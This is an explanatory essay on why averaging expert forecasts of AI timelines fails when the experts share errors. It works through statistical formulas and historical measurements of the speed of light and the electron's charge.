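# Correlated error in expert surveys of AI timelines and risk

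## When averaging many expert estimates works, and when it fails

Surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask researchers or experienced forecasters when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely AI is to cause a disaster such as human extinction. The organisers then publish the mean or median of the answers as a single *aggregate forecast*. Averaging works because people err in different directions and their errors partly cancel, but it does not remove an error that all the respondents make together. Statisticians call such errors correlated. A plainer term is *shared error*, as distinct from the *individual error* peculiar to each respondent. How reliable a published average is depends on how much of the error in AI surveys is shared and whether it points the same way each time.

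One large survey will serve as the example. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Together the answers put a 50% chance on *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) by 2047, HLMI being machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Only 1,714 of the 2,778 received and answered that particular question.)

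A sample this large gives a reliable estimate of what AI researchers think. If the organisers asked a second sample from the same population the same question, they would almost certainly get a year close to 2047 again. That would be enough for an election poll, which aims to measure voters' opinions. But here the opinions are used to estimate a date, and thousands of people can agree closely on a wrong date. Grace and colleagues warn against treating their respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

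### The error of an average

Suppose that expert *i* names a year, and that the event later happens in some other year. The difference is the expert's error, positive if the expert named too late a date. It has three components:

error of expert *i* = b + s + uᵢ

The first, b, is a constant, usually called *directional bias*. It is the error that experts of this sort make on question after question, such as always expecting progress too late. The second, s, is random and averages zero over many questions, but on any one question it is the same for every expert. For example, a breakthrough that no one foresaw would make every forecast too late by the same number of years. The last, uᵢ, is the individual error, which differs from person to person and is independent of everyone else's.

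Let σ² be the total variance of the two random components, and let ρ (rho) be the fraction of it that comes from s. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two experts' random errors. It is 0 if those errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

Now average n experts. The constant b appears in every answer, so it survives intact. So does s. The individual errors have variance (1 − ρ)σ² each, and the variance of their average is that figure divided by n. The components are unrelated to one another, so their mean squares add up:

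mean squared error of the average = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The number of experts, n, divides only the individual error term. As n grows, that term approaches zero and the mean squared error approaches b² + ρσ², so adding more experts cannot reduce the error below that level.

The derivation assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated, which is never quite true. However, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the random part of the formula holds for any pattern of variances and correlations if one averages over all possible groups of n experts from the panel. In that case, σ² is the experts' average variance, and ρ is the average covariance between pairs divided by σ².

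### The effective number of experts

A convenient way to express the damage is to ask how many fully independent experts would give an average as reliable as the one obtained. Independent experts numbering m have a random error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) and solving for m gives the *effective number of experts*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is positive, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1/ρ independent experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived this result for normally distributed errors and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The result surprised people in the field, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) set out to explain intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

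Suppose 2,778 experts have no directional bias, and their errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 20 years. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 20/√2,778, or about 0.4 years. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, the standard error is 20 × √0.3003, or about 11 years, the same as for about 3.3 independent experts. Counting only the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question barely changes the last two figures. The table below gives the same calculation for other correlations and for a panel of ten.

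| Correlation ρ | Typical error of 10 experts (years) | Typical error of 2,778 experts (years) | Effective number among the 2,778 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 1.2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in data, removes most of the benefit of a very large sample. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, surveying thousands of experts instead of ten reduces the typical error by only about a year. If the experts also share a directional bias (b) of 10 years, the typical error rises from 11 years to nearly 15, which makes the survey less accurate than the average of two unbiased, independent experts.

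Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of HLMI, because the true date is still unknown. In economics, where outcomes are published every quarter, ρ can be measured, and it is high. Diebold and colleagues estimated it at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for forecasts of inflation, using data from 1968 to 2023 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The poll has had about forty participants in recent decades. By the formula above, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and between 1.5 and 1.7 on inflation. For next-quarter growth, going from one forecaster to five cut the mean squared error by 16%, and going from five to fifteen cut it by less than three more percentage points.

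Errors are less correlated in other human crowds than among professional economists. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the correlation between members at 0.1 to 0.3, which would cap the effective number of independent estimates at between three and ten. Spiro also tested three older language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so three models from three companies amount to 1.2 independent sources. The value of 0.3 in the example is at the top of the range for ordinary crowds but well below the range for professional economists, so it is not a pessimistic choice. AI researchers may well resemble the economists more, since they read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks.

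### Medians and confidence intervals

Reporting a median instead of a mean doesn't remove an error that respondents share. If every respondent's estimate is ten years too late, the median is also ten years too late. A median does protect against a few wild answers, which is useful in expert data. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked at expert panels whose questions had known answers and found that the experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. One such error can move a mean a long way.

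The same is true of any averaging method whose result shifts by ten years when all its inputs shift by ten years, as every sensible method's does. For example, Grace and colleagues got the 2047 figure by fitting a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. If all the individual curves lie too far to the right, so does their average.

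Confidence intervals are misleading because they leave out shared error. Survey organisers compute the interval from the spread of the answers around their average. Since b and s are in every answer and also in the average, they cancel when the average is subtracted from each answer, leaving only individual error. In the example with σ = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the answers would show a standard deviation of about 17 years. Divided by the square root of 2,778, this gives a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.6 years around an average whose typical error is 11 years. Raising ρ narrows the interval further because more of the error cancels, and the width would fall to zero if all the experts made exactly the same error.

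A published interval describes how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of the people it sampled. Grace and colleagues' interval for 2023 is visibly narrower than the one for their smaller 2022 survey. They explain under the graph that the sample had grown and that respondents' predictions had not converged. A reader who sees only the graph could easily conclude that the predictions had converged.

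### What the diversity prediction theorem promises

People who defend the wisdom of crowds often appeal to a piece of algebra that the social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls the diversity prediction theorem. Write c for the crowd's average, θ for the truth and xᵢ for the individual answers. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their answers, meaning the variance of those answers around their own average. This follows from splitting each member's error, xᵢ − θ, into (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), where c is the average answer and θ is the true value, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

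Page illustrates it with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which visitors to a livestock fair guessed the weight of an ox. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0, their diversity (the variance of the guesses) was 2,955.4, and the squared error of the average guess was the difference, 0.6. A typical visitor was therefore off by about 54 pounds, and the average guess was off by less than one.

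Since diversity is never negative, the theorem guarantees that the squared error of the average estimate is no larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. This holds without assuming independence or anything else. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem only rearranges the familiar decomposition of error into bias and variance, and the derivation above supports this. Because the identity holds for any set of numbers, it cannot be used to determine whether a particular crowd is close to the truth.

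Suppose three experts expect HLMI in 2040, 2047 and 2054. Their average is 2047, and their diversity, the mean squared distance from that average, is about 33. If HLMI arrives in 2047, the experts' average squared error is also about 33, and the crowd's error is zero. If it arrives in 2030, the experts' average squared error is about 322, and the crowd's estimate is off by 17 years. The diversity is the same in both cases because it depends only on the forecasts. It can be calculated on the day of the survey, so it doesn't indicate when HLMI will arrive or how accurate the crowd's estimate will be.

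More diversity does not necessarily help either. If the expert who said 2054 is replaced by one who says 2100, and HLMI again arrives in 2030, diversity rises from 33 to 718. But the members' average squared error rises more, from 322 to 1,763, and the error of the crowd's average grows from 17 years to 32. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, states that the more diverse of two sets of answers has the more accurate average if both sets lie at the same average distance from the truth. Adding diversity often increases that distance. The post also shows that the theorem, and so this condition, holds for many measures of distance besides squared error. Romaniega (2023), in a critique of mathematical arguments for diversity, stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. If all the members are nearly right, their average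 must be too, but very diverse answers can have an average far from the truth.

Agreement among experts is not a sign of accuracy either. Cooke found that it did not predict how well a panel performed. Nothing in the formulas implies that it should, because experts can agree when each has a small error or when they share a large one.

### Where shared error comes from

According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), averaging uncontroversially works when judgments are largely unbiased and largely independent. These conditions go back to Galton, and expert surveys can break them in at least five ways.

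- Common information: the experts have read the same papers and seen the same results, and what is missing from these is missing for everyone.
- Common method: people with similar training draw their conclusions in similar ways, for example by continuing the same trend line.
- Mutual influence: experts hear one another's estimates and move towards them, which is called *herding*.
- Who is asked: a survey of AI researchers collects the views of people who know AI and may have no special skill at forecasting.
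- How the question is worded: one wording of the HLMI question put the 50% date 17 years away, and another put it 34 years away.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) quotes descriptions of the first three from the 1980s and models the first two. In the model, each expert sees the same clues, gives each clue a weight, adds up the results and makes some random errors. The correlation between two experts rises with the correlation between the clues, the number of clues and the similarity of the experts' weights. If both experts weight all the clues equally, their correlation is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the variance of an expert's random errors divided by the variance of the error-free judgment. If δ is 0.25, the correlation is 0.8. Experts who make larger random errors would be less correlated, which is another reason not to value disagreement for its own sake.

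Broomell and Budescu also collect measured correlations between experts: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Their model concerns correlation between opinions, which can differ from correlation between errors. For example, experts who were exactly right on every case would have perfectly correlated opinions and no errors. The figures do suggest that experts who see the same evidence seldom reach independent conclusions.

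Even a modest overlap in evidence can produce a damaging correlation. Suppose that each expert's estimate rests 40% on a source that everyone has read and 60% on private evidence, and that the two are equally unreliable. The shared part of the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, the individual part is 0.6² = 0.36, and ρ is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. A large panel therefore has an effective size of only about three, even though its members rely mostly on their own evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) addresses this problem from the position of the person who receives the advice and must allow for opinions that partly repeat one another.

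Experts can make their average estimate less accurate by influencing one another, even when this introduces no new mistake. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which seeing other people's predictions made the predictions more correlated and could make the crowd less accurate. Most of the AI surveys collect answers privately, which prevents herding during the survey but doesn't remove the influence of years of conferences, blog posts and earlier published surveys.

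The choice of respondents and the wording of the question tend to contribute to the constant b, because an organiser who asks the same kind of people the same question every year repeats any distortion these introduce. Missing information is more often temporary, so it tends to contribute to s.

### One surprise counted many times

Whether b or s caused an error matters a great deal for correcting the next forecast, though it hardly matters to someone who has already relied on the wrong one. If a panel's predicted dates are always ten years too late, an analyst can subtract ten years from its next answer. If the dates were too late because of one development that nobody could have foreseen, the same subtraction will probably make the next answer worse.

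We can't tell from a single miss whether the cause was bias or surprise, because the panel's error is b + s and we see only the sum. Looking at many questions helps separate the two if the outcomes are independent, since surprises should then vary in direction while a bias persists. But the outcomes may be correlated. Suppose a panel forecasts AI scores on twenty benchmarks for the following year, and then someone finds a better training method that raises all twenty scores. The record will show twenty underestimates, all caused by the same surprise.

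The formula for the effective number of experts also applies to questions. Twenty questions whose outcomes are correlated at 0.8 carry as much information as about 1.2 independent questions (20/(1 + 19 × 0.8)). The average of the twenty misses therefore estimates the panel's bias only about 10% more precisely than a single miss would. If the questions are independent, a panel with no directional bias has about a one-in-a-million chance of erring on the late side on all twenty. If the misses are normally distributed and correlated at 0.8, the chance is about 18%. A run of misses in one direction is therefore only weak evidence of a lasting bias, though it isn't evidence against one.

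The effects of a surprise can also last. Diebold and colleagues describe a simple process that would produce equally correlated errors. Each forecaster's error is a multiple of one common factor plus private noise, and the common factor in each quarter is some fraction of its value in the previous quarter plus a new shock. If the fraction is 0.8, about 40% of a shock remains a year later. A panel whose errors followed this process could miss in the same direction for several quarters in a row and still have no long-term bias.

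Forecasters would share some error even if they all knew the true probabilities. Spiro measures error on yes-or-no questions as the predicted probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an event has a true chance of 30% and then happens, every forecaster who correctly said 30% has an error of −0.7. Part of the correlation of 0.77 between the language models must come from this effect. The models' average signed error is better evidence of bias. Over the 568 questions, all three models put the probability of "yes" too high, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The questions covered politics, economics, health and technology, so no single event could have decided most of them.

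The correlations for the economists mix the two components in a similar way. Diebold and colleagues assume that errors average zero and compute ρ from the raw errors, without first subtracting their mean, so any constant bias the forecasters shared would raise ρ. Separating out that bias would require averaging the signed errors over many separate episodes, and a 55-year record contains far fewer recessions and bursts of inflation than quarters.

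## Physical constants: a century of error bars that were too narrow

Physics has a longer record than economic forecasting, and clearer answers. The speed of light is the same in every experiment, and later experiments measure it far more accurately than earlier ones did. For most of the past century, physicists have also published each value with an estimate of its error, so we can now check how often those estimates were large enough.

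### What an error bar claims to cover

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes one way to measure the speed of light. Light travels from a spinning mirror to a fixed mirror and back. By the time it returns, the spinning mirror has turned slightly, which displaces the image of the light source. The experimenter calculates the speed from the displacement, then corrects the result for known disturbances such as air in the light's path.

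Physicists call the scatter of repeated readings random error. Systematic error comes from a fault in the apparatus or the corrections and affects every reading alike. Like the error shared by a panel of experts, it doesn't show in the scatter, and averaging doesn't remove it.

Youden's 1961 article *Systematic Errors* gives an example from a measurement of gravitational acceleration. The experimenters made 32 drops using one measuring rule and 32 using another. The readings with each rule had a standard deviation of less than 1 milligal (a thousandth of a centimetre per second per second), so each average should have been accurate to within about 0.1 or 0.2 milligals, but the two averages differed by 1.5 milligals.

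Youden imagined an experiment with ten components, each of which shifts the result up or down by one unit at random. The shifts partly cancel, but in about one experiment in three the result is still off by at least four units, and in about one in nine by at least six. An experimenter who has checked that every component is accurate to one unit can easily report too small an error for the whole experiment.

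Another laboratory with its own apparatus will have different shifts. One laboratory's systematic error therefore behaves like individual error when physicists average results from many laboratories. It becomes shared error only if the laboratories have something in common, such as a wrong value for a quantity they all use in their corrections.

The range in a published result such as 299,774 ± 6 km/s should allow for both random and systematic error. Youden's ideal was an "enduring value", a result whose stated range includes the value that later workers converge on. If the number after the ± is a standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, the range should include the true value 68% of the time. Older papers often give the *probable error* instead, which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the range should include the true value half the time. Some don't make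 clear which of the two they give.

### Recommended values and least squares

Laboratories seldom get exactly the same value for a physical constant, so someone has to choose the value that everyone else will use. Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, took on this job in the late 1920s. Bokulich and Bocchi describe in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* how he searched the literature, reworked old data with better corrections and threw out results that looked unreliable. He often combined the rest by least squares, a method that surveyors and astronomers already used.

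Suppose that several laboratories report values xᵢ with standard deviations σᵢ. Least squares picks the value x that makes the sum of ((xᵢ − x)/σᵢ)² as small as possible. The answer is a weighted average:

x = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), with standard deviation 1/√Σ(1/σᵢ²)

A measurement with half the stated error gets four times the weight. The same principle works for several constants at once when equations link them. One equation, for example, links the Rydberg constant, which describes the spectrum of hydrogen, to the speed of light, Planck's constant and the electron's mass and charge. An *adjustment* finds the values that satisfy all such equations while staying as close as possible to the measurements. An international committee called CODATA has overseen this work since the late 1960s. *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Taylor and Cohen, 1990) reports that CODATA's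 1986 adjustment considered 38 measurements of 12 kinds.

The formula for the standard deviation assumes that the measurements' errors are independent, which corresponds to ρ = 0 for a panel of experts. Under that assumption, every additional measurement narrows the error bar. Birge knew of this limitation and warned that least squares suits only observations with accidental errors.

Committees could widen the error bars to allow for unknown errors, but Taylor and Cohen, who carried out the 1986 adjustment, reject demands for "safe" uncertainties. Bokulich and Bocchi explain that this is because narrow bars make it easier to notice when two results conflict, and such conflicts help physicists find their mistakes. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls the choice a dilemma of safety versus precision. Narrow bars suit the search for mistakes, but they mislead readers who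 take them as a prediction of where the value will finally settle.

### The speed of light from 1929 to 1957

In 1929 Birge compared three methods of measuring the speed of light and recommended 299,796 ± 4 km/s, a result Albert Michelson had published in 1927. The present value, exact by definition since 1983, is 299,792.458 km/s, so the range just included it. In 1935 Michelson's collaborators published an apparently more precise result, about 20 km/s lower, based on nearly 3,000 observations over two years. Physicists using a different technique then obtained similar figures, and in 1941 Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s.

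The table shows the measurements that Isaac lists. The last column gives each result's distance from the present value divided by that result's stated error, with a minus sign if the result was too low.

| Measurement | Value (km/s) | Stated error | Distance in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | −3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | −1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | −2.1 |
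| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | −1.2 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | +0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | +1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +1.0 |

Combining the four results from 1935 to 1941 by least squares gives 299,773.3 ± 4.6. That is below the present value by 4.2 times its stated error, a larger multiple than for any of the four alone. Combining them reduced the stated error but barely changed the actual error, because all four were too low by similar amounts.

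Birge based his 1941 recommendation on eight results, which six investigators had obtained by four different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors implied. Looking back in 1957, Birge was surprised that the remaining errors were all in the same direction. He suspected that experimenters had stopped looking for mistakes once they got close to the accepted value.

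Birge's judgment also contributed. The 1935 observations formed a sharp peak with long tails, and Birge got the error of ±6 by treating the tails as bad data. The standard deviation of all the observations is 13.3, which would put the present value less than 1.5 standard deviations away.

Engineers noticed the problem during the Second World War while using Oboe, a British radar system that guided bombers by calculating their position from the travel time of radio signals. Isaac reports that the official speed of light produced consistent discrepancies, and that a value of 299,787.6 km/s largely removed them. After new measurements were made following the war, a 1953 adjustment dropped every measurement before Aslakson's, and in 1957 an international body adopted 299,792.5 ± 0.4 km/s.

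The recommended range for the speed of light excluded the present value for less than 20 years, though some accounts say about 25. Birge first suggested 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1934, and its replacements came in the early 1950s. Isaac puts the miss at four standard deviations. If Birge's ±4 was a probable error, as his usual practice suggests, the miss was about 2.8 standard deviations, which is still outside a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time.

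### How often the error bars failed

One bad episode doesn't show that physicists generally understate their errors. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examines old measurements of many constants. It divides each measurement's distance from the best modern value by the stated standard deviation, then summarises the results with two measures.

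- The *interquartile index* is the share of true values that fall inside the middle half of the stated distribution, which for a normal distribution means within 0.67 standard deviations. It should be 50%.
- The *surprise index* is the share that fall outside the central 98%, or more than about 2.3 standard deviations away. It should be 2%.

If we treat the stated errors as standard deviations, the eight measurements in the table have an interquartile index of 25% (two of eight) and a surprise index of 12.5% (one of eight). Eight results are too few to prove anything, but Henrion and Fischhoff's larger samples also contained too many surprises. The surprise index was 7% for 306 estimates of elementary particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If the errors were normally distributed, a surprise index of 14% would mean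 that they were typically 1.6 times as large as stated, and 57% would mean about four times.

Henrion and Fischhoff found that error bars were also too narrow for the recommended values of physical constants, including Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the electron's mass and charge. The people who chose these values had compared many experiments and tried to allow for every source of error.

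Volunteers asked to give ranges for quantities that can be looked up do worse than physicists. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports typical surprise indices of 20% to 45% in such studies, against roughly 10% to 40% for physical constants. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which twice as many true values fell outside the 50% ranges as inside them, an interquartile index of about 33%.

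Youden also collected 15 estimates of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, published between 1895 and 1961. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, reprints the list and notes that each estimate after the first fell outside the range given by its predecessor. This is a harsh test, because the newer estimate has an error too. If two equally accurate measurements both had correct error bars of one standard deviation, the later one would still fall outside the earlier one's range almost half the time, but 14 misses in 14 comparisons would be very unlikely.

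Comparing the ranges with the modern value for the Earth-Sun distance is fairer. Astronomers have fixed it at 149,597,870,700 metres, or about 92.956 million miles (Brumfiel, *"Astronomical Unit," or Earth-Sun Distance, Gets an Overhaul*). Only two of the 15 ranges contain that figure. In 1958, researchers at the Millstone Hill radar station in Massachusetts claimed an accuracy of 1,000 miles, but their measurement was off by about 82,000 miles.

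More recent data show the same problem well beyond the famous constants. David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. It divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by the stated uncertainty of that difference. Under a normal distribution, about one pair in 1.7 million should disagree by more than five standard deviations, but such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common. The differences often came close to a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that 13% of its values lie more than five widths from the centre.

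Particle physicists have learned to expect error bars that are too narrow. By convention, they claim a discovery only when a result lies more than five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts. Bailey attributes this rule to experience with results that later experiments failed to confirm.

### Did errors in the same period lean the same way?

None of these counts shows that physicists had errors in common. The surprise index does not depend on whether a result was too high or too low, so it would be large even if every laboratory had independently underestimated its own systematic error. Bailey's method can't detect shared error, because subtracting one measurement from another cancels any error they share.

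Evidence of shared error has to come from measurements that agreed with one another and were later found to be wrong. Examples include measurements of the speed of light and of the charge of the electron, where the error went unsuspected for about 15 years. Henrion and Fischhoff mention a third case, a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

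People retell these cases because they are striking, so they can't show how common the problem is. A few results that all err in the same direction are also only weak evidence of a shared error. Youden pointed out that two independent results have an even chance of lying on opposite sides of the truth, and that three have a 75% chance of including at least one on each side. By the same reasoning, four independent results would all fall on one side about one time in eight. The speed-of-light results from 1935 to 1941 are more suspicious because they lay within 5 km/s of one another and were all wrong by at least 16 km/s.

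Youden's list of Earth–Sun distances is a somewhat better test because it covers a series of estimates. Of the 13 ranges that missed the modern value, ten were too low and three too high. If misses in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so this is only slight evidence that the errors shared a direction. Most of the estimates were also scattered. The exceptions are two radar results, from Millstone Hill in 1958 and Jodrell Bank in England in 1959, which differed by 2,000 miles but were both about 80,000 miles too low.

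Several of the recommended values turned out to be wrong at once, but their errors were not independent. The constants are linked by equations, and Taylor and Cohen note that the results of an adjustment are correlated. An error in the electron's charge therefore spread to many other atomic constants. Counting each of them as a separate failure is the same mistake as treating twenty correlated benchmark forecasts as twenty independent tests.

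The 1986 adjustment held up better. Taylor and Cohen checked it against four years of newer measurements, most considerably more precise. The recommended values would generally have moved by less than two of their stated standard deviations, though the Rydberg constant had moved by 2.8. Taylor and Cohen were checking their own work after a short time, so they could have missed an error common to the old and new experiments. Still, the result does not support the idea that every generation of constants has a large shared error.

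The evidence that researchers understated their uncertainty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they shared errors. Understated uncertainty appears in thousands of measurements from many fields. Shared error clearly affected some constants, but nobody has shown that this is typical.

Even the shared errors in measurements of the speed of light changed direction over time. Birge calculated that five measurements made before 1907 had a weighted average of 299,873 km/s, about 80 km/s too high. The results of the 1930s were too low. In the notation used for experts' errors, the shared error looks like the varying component s rather than the constant b, so lowering the 1930s results to correct for the earlier error would have made them less accurate.

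### From measurements to forecasts

Physicists had good instruments, training in statistics and colleagues eager to find their mistakes, and they still underestimated their errors. Forecasters have fewer of these advantages and seem to underestimate their errors even more, judging by Hammitt and Shlyakhter's figures. In their model, the true standard deviation exceeds the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. The parameter u is, loosely, the size of the unsuspected errors relative to the ones people allowed for. When u is zero, the distribution is normal and 5% of true values fall more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate. Past physical measurements fit a u of about 1, which raises the share to about 25%. Projections of population and energy use fit a u of about 3, and the share is almost half.

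The energy figure depends on the analysts' assumption that the range between the forecasters' upper and lower values covered one standard deviation either side. The forecasters did not say how likely the outcome was to fall within that range. If they meant it to cover less than one standard deviation either side, their performance was less bad than the model implies.

In an AI survey, the closest counterpart to a physicist's error bar is the range of dates that each respondent considers likely, not the confidence interval around the survey's average. The history of physical constants gives good reason to suspect that these ranges are too narrow, but much less reason to assume that their centres are all too early or all too late.

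The main difference from AI surveys is that physicists could correct the wrong speed of light by measuring it with radar and other new equipment. Repeating an AI survey mostly measures the same opinions again, and no instrument can observe the arrival date of HLMI beforehand, because it depends on future events such as investment and regulation. Survey organisers can copy Youden's approach of changing one component at a time. Rewording the question, for example, shifted the forecast HLMI date by 17 years. But the shift doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, and both may be wrong in the same direction. Youden likewise admitted that comparing the two measuring rules would never expose an error they shared.

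Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out that meteorologists do give well-calibrated forecasts of rain and temperature, because they predict many similar events and quickly learn the results. AI researchers can get comparable feedback only from questions that resolve within a few years, such as when a machine will first win at a particular game. HLMI will arrive at most once, so its arrival can never provide enough cases to calculate a surprise index.

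## The charge of the electron and other cases of herding in science

Laboratories can share an error because they all use the same wrong number in their calculations, or because each adjusts its result towards those already published, which is herding. The published values for the electron's charge suggest that a shared wrong number caused most of the error, although physicists usually describe the case as herding.

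### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan, an American physicist, sprayed tiny drops of oil into the air between two metal plates. He timed each drop as it fell, then switched on an electric field and timed it as it rose. He calculated the drop's radius from the speed of its fall, and its charge from the radius and the two speeds. The charges were all multiples of one unit, the charge of the electron, e.

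Both steps depend on the viscosity of air, η, which determines how strongly air resists a moving drop. The calculated radius is proportional to √η, and the calculated charge to η times the radius, or η^1.5. A 1% error in the viscosity therefore produces an error of about 1.5% in e. Timing more drops doesn't reduce this error, because every calculation uses the same viscosity. Millikan (1910) said that only the measurement of viscosity limited his accuracy.

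In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value of 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs for the charge of the electron. The American Physical Society's *August, 1913* gives his uncertainty as 0.2%. The modern value, exact by definition since 2019, is 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so Millikan's value was 0.6% too low, about three times his stated uncertainty. The American Institute of Physics attributes most of the error to a plausible but wrong value for the viscosity of air. A viscosity 0.4% too low would account for all of it.

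The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) made the aftermath famous in *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation speech at the California Institute of Technology. He said that each new measurement was a little higher than the one before, until the values settled at a higher number. He also said that experimenters looked harder for reasons a result might be wrong when it was well above Millikan's than when it was close to Millikan's.

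Feynman gave no figures. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the published values that its author could find. The table gives most of them in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, along with each measurement's distance from the modern value divided by the measurement's stated error.

| Source | Method | Value | Stated error | Distance in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
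| Millikan, 1913 | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | −3.4 |
| Wadlund, 1928 | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | −4.3 |
| Birge, 1929 | Review | 1.5911 | 0.0016 | −6.9 |
| Bäcklin, 1929 | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | −0.7 |
| Bearden, 1931 | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | +0.9 |
| Bäcklin, 1935 | X-rays | 1.6028 | 0.0008 | +0.8 |
| Bearden, 1935 | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.00017 | +0.7 |
| Söderman, 1935 | X-rays | 1.6030 | 0.0010 | +0.8 |
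| Kellström, 1936 | Oil drops | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | +1.3 |
| Bäcklin and Flemberg, 1936 | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | −6.4 |
| DuMond and Cohen, 1951 | Adjustment | 1.60185 | 0.000023 | −14 |

Feynman's account only partly fits these values. The first three X-ray results rise in order, but three results will do that by chance one time in six. Within three years, they went from Millikan's value to slightly above the modern one, and no later X-ray result was lower than the modern value. The list shows no long series of small steps, although some could be missing from the gap between 1917 and 1928.

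Wadlund's result is the best evidence for herding. The X-ray method measures the spacing of atoms in a crystal, which gives the number of atoms in a given amount of material. Dividing the known total charge on that many ions by their number gives e. The method doesn't depend on the viscosity of air, yet Wadlund's value almost matched Millikan's and was too low by more than four times its stated error. Wadlund may have stopped looking for mistakes once the value was close to Millikan's, but with only one result, the agreement could also be a coincidence.

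The standard value for the viscosity of air explains most of the delay more simply. Anyone who used it in the oil-drop experiment would have repeated Millikan's error without looking at his answer, and the correction came once physicists had a method that didn't need the viscosity. Not everyone followed the consensus, either. In 1936, when the X-ray values were well established, Bäcklin and Flemberg published an oil-drop result even lower than Millikan's.

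### How an accepted value attracts new results

The mechanism Feynman described does not require dishonesty. Suppose the true value of some constant is 100 and the accepted value is 94. An experimenter's apparatus has four undetected faults, which shift the result by +3, +2, −2 and −3. They cancel, so the first result is the correct value, 100. But it looks too high, so the experimenter searches for something that could have raised it, finds the +3 fault and corrects it. The result falls to 97, which still looks high, so the experimenter searches again and corrects the +2 fault. The result is now 95, which looks reasonable, so the experimenter stops searching and publishes it. Both corrections were right, but they made the result less accurate because the faults that lowered it are still there. Researchers at the next laboratory then see two values that agree, 94 and 95.

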